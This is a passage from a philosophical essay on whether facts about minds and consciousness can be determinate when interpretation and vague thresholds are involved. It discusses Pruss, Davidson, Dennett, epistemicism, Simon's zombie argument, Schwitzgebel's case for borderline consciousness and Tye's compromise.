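But the third mind isn't much like a borderline cloud. If its interpretation ascribes a toothache, then either somebody has a third toothache or nobody does, and it is hard to see how the facts could leave this open. Pruss makes a similar point with a brain in which every chip and wire has a twin working in parallel. Someone cuts the junctions between the twins one at a time, and after the last cut there are two separate brains. How many cuts does it take before there are two minds? (Nick Bostrom has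 asked a similar question about partly duplicated brains.) Pruss argues that the second mind can't fade in gradually. It goes through exactly the same states as the original, so if the original is thinking about general relativity, the second either has the same sophisticated thoughts or doesn't think at all.

Defenders could say that there is a precise threshold score, though nobody can find out what it is, so the number of minds is always definite. But then a tiny change in an interpretation's score would create or destroy a subject, perhaps one that is thinking about relativity. Pruss shows how strange this could be by imagining a crowd around A and A\*, in which each person watches one pair of boxes and has orders to blow up both systems if the pair ever differs. The crowd ties A\*\* together more convincingly, so a functionalist might say that the third mind exists only while the crowd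 is watching. If one watcher dozes off, does the mind disappear, even though he would never have had to do anything? Any minimum number of watchers required for the mind to exist looks arbitrary.

Defenders could also drop the threshold and count every mapping. The number of minds would no longer be vague, but by Putnam's recipe and others like it, there would be minds in every rock and wall. Moravec accepted this. In his exchange with Mazer, he wrote that allowing even extreme interpretations doesn't lead to "intellectual or moral disaster", and that people can get real comfort from confiding in a teddy bear that they interpret as a thoughtful listener. Mazer agreed that there are possible worlds in which someone like that is listening, but he thought that nothing about the bear singles out one of those worlds, just as there is no true answer to whether a man is married if a story says only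 that he walks into a bar and orders a beer.

Tomasik also accepts that minds are everywhere. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014), he treats every physical process as a computation with its own kind of consciousness. A whole brain has one kind, and its parts and the larger systems that contain it have others. But he warns against finding full human minds in simple things. He was once carrying flies out of a window in a plastic bag and wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, which moves protons across a cell membrane. He decided that it wasn't, because a proton pump has nothing like the vision, effort and understanding he used to move the flies.

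This deals with the proton pump under its ordinary description, but a wall could still be said to have vision, effort and understanding under a contrived interpretation. Here Tomasik relies on the difference between useful interpretations and what he calls joke interpretations. If a good model of a dog's brain shows that its thirst signals are active, we can predict that the dog will go to its water bowl, but finding the same signals in the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where the molecules will go next. He also has a practical answer for someone who worries that she might be a pattern in a wall. Her choices have predictable effects only through systems that implement her reliably, so she can ignore the walls when she decides what to do. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain why she finds herself with orderly experiences.

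Tomasik can treat the wall's thirst as negligible because he thinks how conscious a thing is depends on how much moral concern we feel about it. Someone who believes in determinate minds can't dismiss the thirst this way. If the interpretation of the wall has its own mind and ascribes thirst to that mind, then the mind is really thirsty, however long and useless the interpretation is.

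## Whether determinate facts can rest on vague ones

Anyone who accepts a single best interpretation, or a mind for every good one, has to say how good an interpretation must be, and the answer seems to be vague. This vagueness matters less if the determinacy principle is false. A functionalist could then admit that minds depend on interpretation and that interpretation is indeterminate in many ways, and still maintain that the woman with the restaurant bill is determinately thinking about numbers.

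It is easy to confuse the principle with its converse. Suppose that one fact, *F*, grounds another fact, *D*. It is plausible that if *F* determinately obtains, then so does *D*. Richardson (2023), in *Derivative Indeterminacy*, notes that this has the form of a standard rule about necessity. With Δ for "it is determinate that", the rule is

Δ(*F* → *D*) → (Δ*F* → Δ*D*).

The determinacy principle goes the other way, from Δ*D* to Δ*F*, and the rule doesn't support that inference. A comparison with necessity helps explain why. On a wet day, the rain makes it true that it is raining or not raining. The disjunction is necessary, but the rain is contingent, since the day could have been dry. If a necessary fact can have a contingent ground, a determinate fact might have an indeterminate one.

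### Mountains, elections and disjunctions

Mount Everest has no exact boundary, and nothing settles whether some boulders near its foot belong to the mountain or the valley. Yet Everest is determinately over 8,000 metres high, because every acceptable way of drawing its boundary includes the summit, which is about 8,849 metres above sea level.

A defender of the determinacy principle can reply that Everest's height depends on its summit, which is clearly part of the mountain, and not on its boundary, so one determinate fact rests on another. Countless exact masses of rock have an equal claim to be Everest, but *A Unified Theory of Truth and Reference* (Smith and Brogaard 2000) allows many different things to make the same judgement true. Any of these masses would make it true that Everest rises above 8,000 metres, because each of them determinately does.

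She could also deny that any vague sentence is strictly true. *Vague so untrue* defends this view, holding that only completely precise sentences can be true and that people harmlessly ignore the vagueness of the others. "Everest is over 8,000 metres high" then isn't true, so it isn't a counterexample. But "she is thinking about numbers" is also vague, so it isn't true either, and the principle no longer has a determinate mental fact to apply to.

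An election can have a determinate winner even if the exact vote totals are indeterminate. Suppose 10,000 people vote. Adams has 5,200 clear ballots, Baker has 4,700, and the other 100 are doubtful. Some ballots are doubtful only because the clerks can't read the mark of a voter who knew whom she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these relative borderline cases, in which the question has an answer but we lack the means to find it. Suppose instead that the 100 doubtful ballots are absolute borderline cases, in which there is no answer to find, perhaps because undecided voters drew marks across the line between the two names. Then nothing settles the exact totals. Adams has somewhere between 5,200 and 5,300 votes and Baker has between 4,700 and 4,800, so Adams has determinately won.

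The result seems to depend on the totals, which are indeterminate. The defender can answer that it depends on the clear ballots. Adams has 5,200 of these, more than half of all the votes, so he would win however the clerks treated the doubtful ballots.

The same answer is available for words with an indeterminate meaning. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses how people used "heavier than" before Newton. They didn't distinguish mass from weight, and nothing in their usage settles which they were comparing. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in their sense. But if one object exceeds another in both mass and weight, it is determinately heavier. The defender can say that this rests on two determinate facts, one about mass and one about weight.

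These answers preserve the principle, but they also keep it from counting against interpretivism in clear cases. An interpretivist can likewise say that the woman's thinking about numbers rests on what every acceptable interpretation ascribes to her, and anyone who accepts that Adams wins on his clear ballots has little ground to object.

Suppose Harry is a borderline case of baldness. According to supervaluationism, "Harry is bald or Harry is not bald" is determinately true, although neither half is. On the usual view of grounding, a disjunction is true because one of its halves is true. Richardson gives this as a typical case of grounding, along with a book that is coloured because it is yellow. The only possible grounds are therefore that Harry is bald and that he isn't, and both are indeterminate. Which one grounds the disjunction depends on which side of Harry the cut-off for baldness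 lies. So it is determinate that the disjunction has a ground, but indeterminate which.

In *Vagueness and grounding*, Pruss (2013) proposed that a true precisification of a vague claim grounds that claim. Brian Cutter objected that when a claim is indeterminate, it and its negation both have true precisifications, so both would have grounds. Pruss suggested in reply that it may be only vaguely true that the precisification grounds the claim. Mariani's *Indeterminacy* similarly proposes that the links between fundamental facts and the facts that depend on them can be indeterminate.

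The defender could deny that the disjunction about Harry is true, on the grounds that if the facts settle neither half, they don't settle the whole. But as *Rejecting Excluded Middle* (2017) points out, nobody can establish this without first deciding whether "S or not S" is a necessary truth, which is the point in dispute. Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, describes an awkward consequence of this denial. It seems definitely false that a colour patch on the border between red and pink is both colours. It follows by familiar rules of logic that the patch is definitely either not red or not pink, although each half of that disjunction is borderline.

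Donnelly (2025) explains in *Vagueness without truth functionality?* that, under supervaluation, whether a disjunction of borderline claims is determinately true depends on its content. "Harry is bald or the patch is red" isn't determinately true, because the two claims are unrelated and some precisifications make both false.

A better reply for the defender is that the halves of a disjunction don't ground it. McSweeney (2020), in *Debunking logical grounding*, argues that philosophers who see grounding in such cases confuse metaphysics with semantics. The meaning of "or" fixes when a disjunctive sentence is true, and this need not involve one fact depending on another. The defender can then say that Harry's exact number of hairs is enough to ground the disjunction, or that a logical truth doesn't need a ground.

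If this reply fails, the determinacy principle does not hold in every case. But the counterexample is the fact that a person is either bald or not bald, which is true of everyone. Only some people have a toothache, and for a mental fact like that to be determinate, the acceptable interpretations still have to agree on it.

### What acceptable interpretations share

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, holds that this agreement is all we need. He compares ascribing beliefs to measuring weights. Suppose one bag of flour weighs 2 kilograms and another weighs 1 kilogram, or about 4.4 and 2.2 pounds. The first bag weighs twice as much as the second on both scales, because converting between any two scales of weight multiplies every number by the same positive constant, which never changes a ratio. The ratio is therefore a fact about the bags, even though we choose whether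 to use 2 or 4.4 for the heavier one.

An interpreter uses her own sentences to record someone's beliefs, much as she might use numbers to record measurements. Sentences suit this purpose because, like beliefs, they can entail one another and be true or false. She may be able to match her sentences to the person's beliefs in several ways that all record the same pattern. Davidson writes that "the invariant is the fact of the matter," meaning that the mental facts are whatever the acceptable ways of matching have in common.

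She does have to use one scheme at a time. In the Rome example, shifting the name but not the predicate makes "Rome is a city in Italy" false, because the area a hundred miles south of Rome isn't a city. Similarly, telling someone that a room is 70 degrees is informative only if they know which scale the speaker is using.

John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of one thought could both be correct, and Jerry Fodor took indeterminacy to threaten the reality of thoughts. Davidson replies that they imagine the mind grasping whatever object an interpreter uses to identify its thought, so that two different objects would mean two different thoughts. He compares this to supposing that being a yard long and being 36 inches long are different conditions of a yardstick. In *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, Davies (1999) explains that something can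 weigh 10 grams without being causally connected to the number 10, and that on the measurement view a believer needs no causal connection to a proposition.

A speaker may object that she knows she means Rome and not somewhere to the south. Davidson agrees that she knows this, but he thinks she has discovered only that she can't substitute "the area a hundred miles south of Rome" for "Rome" in her own language. Someone else could interpret both expressions on the shifted scheme and still assign them different references, so her knowledge doesn't give either expression a unique reference.

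The analogy allows minds to be determinate without a unique interpretation. If the woman thinks the total is wrong on every acceptable interpretation, then she determinately thinks so. But the analogy leaves indeterminate everything on which acceptable interpretations differ, including what a speaker's word "Rome" refers to. *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* observes that describing such a tie between interpretations requires two definite meanings to choose between, so meanings may be determinate even if their connection to words is not. However, this doesn't settle which of two thoughts a person has.

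More is lost when interpretations disagree about truth. One interpretation gives the speaker who calls emeralds "blue" a true belief, and the other gives her a false one. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) asks whether this kind of indeterminacy has any equivalent in measurement, and it is hard to think of one. Converting kilograms to pounds never turns a true statement about weight into a false one. Davidson would say that on either interpretation she knows what she thinks, which is that the things she calls blue are blue. But this tells us much less about her than a belief about the colour of emeralds would.

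Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person could differ enough to predict different actions, with nothing to establish which one describes his real beliefs. Davidson replies that a list of someone's attitudes predicts nothing without a theory of how attitudes lead to actions, and that the same list can support different predictions. So conflicting predictions don't prove that the interpretations themselves conflict. This weakens Dennett's evidence but leaves open how much the acceptable interpretations have in common.

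Davidson admits that the analogy is imperfect. People can agree on the properties of numbers before they weigh anything, but they can't agree on what their sentences mean before they interpret each other, because reaching that agreement already involves interpretation. Another difference matters more for vagueness. The acceptable scales of weight are exactly the positive multiples of any one of them. Nobody has a formula like this for interpretations, and it may be vague which ones are acceptable. Davidson says that his question about attitudes isn't about borderline cases. His analogy deals with choices between equally good interpretations, but it doesn't cover interpretations that get gradually worse.

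### A thousand small steps

Imagine a row of 1,001 systems. The best interpretation of the first system fits it perfectly, with a score of 1.000. The fit falls by 0.001 from each system to the next, reaching 0.000 at the last. A system has a mind if its fit reaches a threshold, and any threshold from 0.500 to 0.700 would be acceptable.

| Fit | Number of systems | Acceptable thresholds on which they have minds |
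|---|---|---|
| 1.000 to 0.700 | 301 | All |
| 0.699 to 0.500 | 200 | Some |
| 0.499 to 0.000 | 500 | None |

A system at 0.9 or 0.700 reaches every acceptable threshold, so it determinately has a mind, even though nothing settles where the threshold is. The system at 0.699 has a mind if the threshold is 0.500 but not if it is 0.700, so it is a borderline case, as are the 199 systems after it.

The row also produces a sorites paradox. A difference of 0.001 seems too small to separate a system with a mind from one without. But if no single step makes a difference, the system at 0.000 must have a mind, since the system at 1.000 has one. Supervaluation avoids this result because exactly one step makes a difference on every acceptable threshold. If the threshold is 0.500, that step is from 0.500 to 0.499, and if it is 0.700, the step is from 0.700 to 0.699. It is therefore determinate that the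 row has a last system with a mind, although no system is determinately the last one. The number of minds in the row could be anything from 301 to 501.

A defender of the determinacy principle can accept all of this by saying that the mind of the system at 0.9 depends on its having a fit of at least 0.700, which is a determinate fact. So clear cases can be determinate whether or not the principle is true. But on either view, if having a mind consists in reaching the vague threshold, the 200 systems in the middle are borderline cases, so having a mind isn't precise.

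The row's borderline zone has sharp edges, like that of "child\*", because 0.700 is a clear case and 0.699 isn't. Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, points out that ordinary vague words don't seem to work this way. It is indeterminate whether a borderline man is bald, and it also seems indeterminate how much hair would make him a borderline case. So suppose the upper limit on acceptable thresholds could itself be anywhere from 0.680 to 0.720. A system at 0.710 is then a clear case on some of these limits and a borderline case on others, while the system at 0.9 is a clear case on all of them.

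### Lines nobody can find

Someone who wants precision could deny that the threshold is vague. According to epistemicism, a word like "bald" has an exact boundary, and a borderline case is one where we can't know which side of the boundary it is on. The threshold for having a mind might be exactly 0.6134, in which case the system at 0.614 would have a mind and the system at 0.613 wouldn't. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, explains our ignorance by how usage fixes meaning. If people used "bald" slightly differently, its boundary would be in a slightly different place, so anyone who guessed right about a man near the boundary would be right by luck.

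Epistemicism is compatible with the determinacy principle, since it leaves nothing indeterminate for a determinate fact to depend on. There is a simple argument for it, which *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* calls Williamson's puzzle. For the system at 0.600, the argument runs:

1. The system has a mind or it doesn't.
2. If it has a mind, then it is determinate that it has one. If it doesn't, then it is determinate that it doesn't.
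3. So it is determinate whether the system has a mind.

A supervaluationist can reject the second step. If the threshold is 0.55, the system has a mind, but not determinately, because it would fall short of a threshold of 0.65. One could also reject the first step, but that means giving up "p or not p" and having to account for the patch that is neither clearly red nor clearly pink.

Most philosophers reject epistemicism because they think nothing settles a borderline case. *Vague Entailment* (2013) describes this as the dominant view. On this view, if Harry is borderline bald, all the facts about his hair, the people we compare him with and our use of the word "bald" don't settle whether he is bald.

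*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* calls the epistemicist position "beyond belief" because it blurs the distinction between questions we can't answer and questions that have no answer. Science needs this distinction. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no test could show whether certain distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, makes a related point about a glass that is two-thirds full. Our reluctance to say whether it is pretty full seems very different from our reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Even someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass wouldn't want to answer.

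The number of candidates is also a problem. *Vague Objects* argues that if epistemicism is true, "Kilimanjaro" might refer to so many nearly identical objects that it is implausible that the name picks out just one. It is just as hard to see how anything we say or do could select 0.6134 over 0.6135.

Epistemicism is least convincing about exact ties. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which an isolated community of English speakers discovers complex numbers independently. They write the two square roots of −1 as "/" and "\\", where we write *i* and −*i*. Swapping *i* and −*i* throughout a mathematical sentence never changes its truth value, so nothing in their mathematics could favour translating "/" as *i* over translating it as −*i*. An epistemicist would have to say that one translation is still correct and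 that nobody can find out which. The AND/OR gate has a similar symmetry.

Some of these objections may be weaker for minds. People who wonder whether a snail feels anything usually feel that there is a fact they don't know, as they do about life on other planets, and they are right if consciousness is precise. But usage would be a strange source for the sharp line between creatures that feel something and creatures that don't, because it may determine which state the word "pain" names but can't determine whether a snail is in that state.

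### Laws with exact thresholds

A basic law of nature could provide a sharp line that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "mind". Under such a law, for example, any system with a fit of at least 0.6134 would have a mind. That number would seem arbitrary, but so do some constants of physics.

Physics also has exact thresholds. A single photon must carry at least about 13.6 electronvolts to free the electron from a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state. But physicists can derive this figure from more basic constants, whereas a basic threshold for minds would have no derivation. A threshold of zero, like the one in integrated information theory, looks less arbitrary, but if every system with a fit above zero had a mind, all but one of the 1,001 systems in the row would have one.

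The law would also need an exact quantity to apply to. Fit depends on how one weighs simplicity against reliability, and simplicity depends on a choice of language. The law would therefore have to specify a set of weights, a privileged language and the threshold, and one could ask why each isn't slightly different.

Davidson thinks there can't be strict laws connecting mental and physical concepts. He once argued for this from the indeterminacy of translation, but later withdrew the argument because measurement is indeterminate in the same harmless way. His later reasons are about what mental concepts are for. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity looks for what would make someone most reasonable by her own standards. Physicists have standards too, but they don't look for rationality in what they study.

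Davidson adds that concepts such as belief and desire, like slipperiness, are causal in a way that strict laws avoid. A road is slippery if it makes things slip under the right conditions, and nobody can fully spell out those conditions. Science may eventually let us replace "slippery" with an exact description of the road's surface. Davidson doesn't think we could replace "believes" in this way without changing the subject, because we want it to give us the person's reasons. These considerations count against an exact law for belief, but they are less clearly relevant to a toothache, since people don't have toothaches for reasons.

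Even if there were an exact law connecting fit with minds, interpretivists would have trouble using it, because fit and minds would then be two different things. A world with other laws could contain systems that fit just as well but had no minds.

### Exact physics with a vague middle

Physical facts could be exact even if interpretation is vague. Exact physical facts might then fix exact mental facts, with only the interpretive description between them being vague.

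Elizabeth Barnes argues that if everything fundamental is determinate, nothing that derives from it can be indeterminate, which would rule out the vague middle level. Her argument relies on the rule that determinacy passes from a ground to what it grounds. For example, if the exact voltages in the AND/OR gate ground the fact that it computes AND, that fact must be determinate.

Richardson replies that the argument fails even if one accepts the rule. The determinate facts ground the fact that something is indeterminate, so in this case the voltages would ground the fact that it is indeterminate whether the gate computes AND. He compares this to contingency. If it is contingent whether it rains tomorrow, that contingency rests on the possibility of rain and the possibility of no rain, and it doesn't require both rain and no rain. *Emerging (In)Determinacy* (2018) offers a formal model in which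 a determinate fundamental level is compatible with indeterminate higher levels.

The same model also allows determinate higher levels above an indeterminate fundamental one. This matters because the exactness of physics is itself an assumption. Barnes thinks metaphysicians should pay more attention to the possibility that fundamental reality is indeterminate. Lee doesn't dispute that this idea makes sense, but warns in *From Indeterminacy in a Fundamental Theory to Fundamental Indeterminacy?* that this isn't enough.

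Connecting the vague middle level to exact minds is harder. Suppose the physical facts give a system a fit of exactly 0.600. If the system can have a mind only by being interpretable well enough, nothing settles whether it has one, however exact the physics is. For the mental fact to be exact, the physical facts would have to fix it directly, not through the interpretation.

For example, when a mercury thermometer sits in a pan of water, the exact motions of the molecules fix the exact height of the mercury. "The water is hot" is a vague description of the same motions. It may be true, but the height of the mercury doesn't depend on whether the water counts as hot.

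The vague description still explains something. If someone asks why the mercury is so high, "because the water is hot" is a good answer. Similarly, the woman's belief that the total is wrong explains why she calls the waiter back. MacFarlane (2020) points out in *Vagueness and Communication* that linguistics, economics, psychology and biology all fall short of the precision that the logician Gottlob Frege demanded of scientific language, yet logic is clearly useful in them. Davidson thinks we settle for explanations of actions that don't fit the laws of physics perfectly because we are so interested in people's reasons.

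But then the physical facts, not the interpretation, would explain why the woman has her belief, and an interpreter would only be describing the belief roughly. Interpretivists can't accept this, because they take the belief to depend on the interpretation. Functionalists could accept it if they identified minds with an exact functional property and treated interpretations as rough guides to it. But they would then face Porter's question of why minds should be identified with that property and not a very similar one, which is as hard to answer as why a threshold should be 0.6134.

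## Whether facts about minds are precise

A threshold like 0.6134 seems arbitrary because nothing explains why a mind should begin exactly there. One response is that minds don't begin at an exact point, because facts about minds are as vague as whatever they depend on. On this view, the man with the toothache is still clearly in pain, but there is no definite fact about whether some systems have a mind, or about exactly what some ordinary people believe.

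### Two interpretations of Ella

Philosophers have found imprecision easiest to accept in facts about belief. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, whether a woman believes something is like whether she has caught a virus, an objective fact about her insides that other people can only guess at. On the second, it is more like whether she has style or talent.

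Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a mild kind of realism about belief, using a picture made of 900 dots as an example. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars across the picture, but random noise has flipped some of the dots. One can send the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. If noise has flipped 90 dots, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 420 bits, so describing the bars saves about half the message. If it has flipped half the dots, the list of exceptions is about as long as the full list, and describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

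Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns in what people do. We predict each other's actions by ascribing beliefs and desires, and we tolerate some mistakes because following every neuron would be hopeless. But two people can use different patterns to predict the same person. In his example, Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella, and they agree about most of what she believes and wants. Where they disagree, sometimes Brown predicts her better and sometimes Jones does, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve. When Brown is wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, he puts it down to noise. Brown also predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can put it down to noise too, and Dennett thinks this is no more of an excuse than Brown's was.

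Evidence from the last moments before she acted would surely have favoured Brown. Dennett agrees, but he says that using it would require studying Ella in more detail than either interpretation does, and both men had chosen to ignore such detail to make prediction easier. He concludes that two reliable and compact interpretations can disagree about something this important without any deeper fact making one of them the true account of her beliefs. He doesn't think that every interpretation is acceptable. Someone who insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, will need another unlikely story to explain that mistake.

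This is a more serious indeterminacy than Davidson's choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, since converting a temperature never changes a prediction. Dennett finds it in machines too. Two people might agree exactly about what a device will do but disagree about which Turing machine it is, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no fact about which machine it really is. Even Jonathan Bennett, whom Dennett had described as thinking that attributions of content can always be highly determinate, replies in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that there is some indeterminacy.

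Dennett's story shows at most that such ties are possible, and he admits that in many cases one interpretation would eventually prove better. The story also works only if no structure in Ella's brain could settle the matter. Fodor thought that beliefs are formulas in a language of the brain. If he was right, a scientist who could read that language would know whether Brown or Jones was closer to the truth, but the scientist would first have to interpret the formulas.

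### Three claims about experience

Many people who accept all this about belief won't accept it about experience. Once we know everything Ella would say, do and expect, it is hard to think what else her believing something could consist in. But if she has a headache, there also seems to be the way it feels to her, and that doesn't seem to depend on whether Brown or Jones has the better system.

Three claims are easily confused here. The first is that an experience is faint. Someone who can only just hear a distant hum has a faint experience, but definitely has one. The second is that it is vague which experience someone has. A light scratch might produce a sensation on the border between pain and a tickle, and there may be no answer about which it is, although the person certainly feels something. The third is that it is vague whether a system has any experience at all. Porter's example of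 the two shades of red concerns the second claim, and his example of the embryo concerns the third.

An experience can also leave details out without being vague in any of these ways. *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false that experience is present* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) gives the example of picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, which definitely feels like something.

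### Simon's argument for precision

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, accepts that experiences can be faint and that "pain" is a vague word, but argues that no creature could be a borderline case of phenomenal consciousness.

Simon starts with how we recognise borderline cases in general. If we learn that Al is 5 feet 10 inches, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall", at least in a roomful of European men of ordinary size, and if we learn that someone earns about $200,000 a year, we can see why that person is a borderline case of "rich". Simon thinks every borderline case has a description like these, which he calls a positive characterization. The description must be true of the case, and the norms for using the word must make it appropriate to treat anything that fits the description as borderline. Those norms must also help explain why the case is borderline. "Borderline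 case of 'tall'" is also true of Al, but it only states that he is borderline, without showing why.

Simon supports this with a contrast. Suppose the philosopher Saul Kripke is right that the word "plus" is indeterminate, so that nothing settles whether it applies to one function or another. Most of us still wouldn't call "plus" vague. Simon thinks this is because competent speakers can in principle be sensitive to vagueness, but we couldn't reasonably expect ordinary speakers to be sensitive to an indeterminacy in "plus".

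The rest of his argument uses zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like conscious people but have no experience. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable. Simon takes this to mean that even a complete physical description of the world wouldn't let us work out that anyone in it is conscious. He thinks adding all the norms for using the word "conscious" wouldn't help, because people who use the word perfectly well are still puzzled about how experience is related to the brain. Now suppose that some physical description *R*, such as an account of a half-awake brain, were a positive characterization of borderline consciousness.

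1. Someone who knew that a creature was *R*, and knew the norms for using "phenomenally conscious", could work out that the creature was a borderline case.
2. A borderline case is not determinately a zombie.
3. She could therefore work out, from physical facts and norms of usage, that not everything is determinately a zombie.
4. If zombies are conceivable, nobody can work this out.

So there is no such *R*. The argument also applies to functional descriptions, such as the description of a signal that reaches almost enough of the brain's systems to count as broadcast.

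Descriptions that mention experience might do better. For example, a creature might definitely feel either pain or nothing, though no fact settles which. Simon replies that we would then need a positive description of borderline pain in a creature with no other feelings, which is just as hard to find. Accounts of drifting off to sleep make borderline experience seem likely, but they are also consistent with experience stopping at an exact moment that nobody can identify. He allows one possible exception, Russellian monism, according to which physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and consciousness comes from matter's inner nature. If that is true, and we someday acquire concepts of this inner nature, we might recognise borderline cases that we can't recognise now.

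The premise about positive characterizations is easier to doubt than the steps about zombies. Suppose scientists discover that being conscious is the same thing as having a certain kind of brain workspace, and that some creatures are borderline cases of having one. Those creatures would then be borderline conscious, though no speaker could have worked this out from the meaning of "conscious". Simon considers a similar example about brain oscillations and says that the description would not be a positive characterization, because the explanation comes entirely from the identity. A physicalist can agree and treat the case as a counterexample to Simon's premise. The premise works well for height and income, but nobody thinks that heights are conceptually cut off from tallness in the way that brain states seem to be from experience.

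Simon's conclusion also applies only to vagueness. He reserves the term "borderline case" for vagueness and explicitly leaves open whether "phenomenally conscious" might be indeterminate in the way that Quine and Kripke discuss. His argument therefore doesn't address cases where two interpretations of a system are equally good but only one ascribes experience to it.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

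Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by eliminating the three alternatives: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest.

The first two options only postpone the question. If every electron is conscious, one can still ask which groups of particles are conscious, and the only way to avoid drawing a line is to say that all groups are, however scattered. Each particle in your body would then belong to a number of conscious systems roughly 10⁷⁹ digits long. Those who deny that anything is conscious will usually still want a word for whatever waking people have and rocks lack, and they can then ask whether that property has borderline cases.

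A sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious is hard to reconcile with most scientific theories, which base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theories, information is conscious when it is available across the brain, but it can be available to more or fewer systems, for longer or shorter times. Defenders of a sharp line might reply that gradual changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes or a loaded beam snaps. Schwitzgebel points out that even these changes take a little time. They are also easy to notice because many properties change together. The evidence doesn't show a sudden and general change in the brain every time experience starts or stops. People dream in several stages of sleep, for instance, and are sometimes conscious under anaesthesia. If experience could switch on while memory, attention and planning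 hardly changed, the switch would make almost no difference to what anyone does.

The sharp line might instead separate no experience from the tiniest possible amount of it, as a single penny separates having money from having none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have only that tiny amount. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than one grey dot. Ants and snails also have senses with some detail, and anyone looking for a simpler case soon reaches things as simple as thermostats. This argument assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses, which is plausible, but a defender of the sharp line could deny it.

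The remaining option is that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel suggests looking for them in snails, fetuses and people coming round from anaesthesia, and in parts of an otherwise conscious mind. In a typical experiment, people see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it. If it appears for only 30 milliseconds, they ordinarily don't consciously see it, though it may still influence what they do later. For lengths of time in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything, and perhaps sometimes there is no fact about whether they did. Schwitzgebel recognises that their uncertainty alone doesn't show this. He claims only that there are borderline cases somewhere, without committing himself to any one of these examples.

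His argument assumes a broadly scientific picture of consciousness. Someone who is certain that borderline consciousness is impossible can use the same reasoning to reject that picture, as Goff does. The choice depends on how good the reasons for that certainty are.

### Imagining the middle

The main reason to think that facts about minds are precise is that nobody can imagine a borderline case of experience. If we try to imagine how things are for a borderline snail, we either imagine some dim experience, which is already an experience, or we imagine none. Schwitzgebel feels the force of this but thinks we are asking for something paradoxical, because we want to know what a borderline state would be like when, by definition, there isn't determinately anything it would be like. He compares this to refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until it matches a sample of definite green.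 Similarly, a schoolchild's inability to picture 3*i* sheep is no objection to imaginary numbers.

Resistance to borderline cases of consciousness may come partly from the phrase "something it is like", which seems to leave no room between something and nothing. Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, doubts that this phrase picks out consciousness at all. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that complete sedation is like being in a dreamless sleep. It seems to follow that there is something it is like to be completely sedated, though the patient won't be conscious. Perkins thinks such phrases concern similarity. If he is right, we can't settle the issue by insisting that half of something is already something. But Schwitzgebel introduces consciousness through examples, such as a pinch on the back of the hand, and most people still resist the idea that consciousness in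 this sense could have borderline cases.

Antony's *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* bases an argument on our failure to imagine borderline cases of consciousness. As Schwitzgebel explains it, to understand a vague concept we must be able to conceive of a series of cases running gradually from clear non-examples to clear examples. We can do this for baldness by varying the amount of hair, but for consciousness there is nothing to vary. Having a point of view already implies being conscious, and brain structure isn't part of the concept, since dualists and materialists share it. Schwitzgebel replies that this may show only that we don't fully understand the concept. In 1500 people might well have thought that there were borderline cases between lead and gold, and that being alive was all or nothing. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse, yet they could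 still talk about gold and living things. Similarly, he replies to Simon that our inability to describe a borderline case well is weak evidence that there are none.

A sharper objection is that one bald man can be closer to the borderline of baldness than another, whereas any two conscious states seem equally and completely conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague words also have clear cases that are all equally clear. Cars, bicycles and buses are all fully and equally vehicles, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

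Geoffrey Hall (2023), in *Is Consciousness Vague?*, criticises Antony and Simon on different grounds, which concern the logic of vagueness and how vagueness limits knowledge. Many philosophers hold that if it is vague whether something is so, nobody can know that it is so. It may also be vague which creatures are borderline conscious. In that case, nobody could know of a particular snail that it is borderline conscious, and we should expect to have no clear examples even if there are many borderline creatures.

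### Tye's compromise

Tye used to think consciousness was vague. One of his examples was a person with headphones who hears quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she has heard one. He now says she is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence, so only the content of her experience changes. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* he presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on physical properties such as brain activity, it must have borderline cases. But he can't conceive of any, so it must also be sharp.

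His solution is to divide consciousness into two parts. Every basic particle has what he calls consciousness\*, a bare feeling that has no content and admits no borderline cases. A person or an animal is conscious when consciousness\* passes from its particles to states that represent the world and are "poised" to guide thought and action. A rock has no states poised in this way, so it isn't conscious, even though its particles have consciousness\*.

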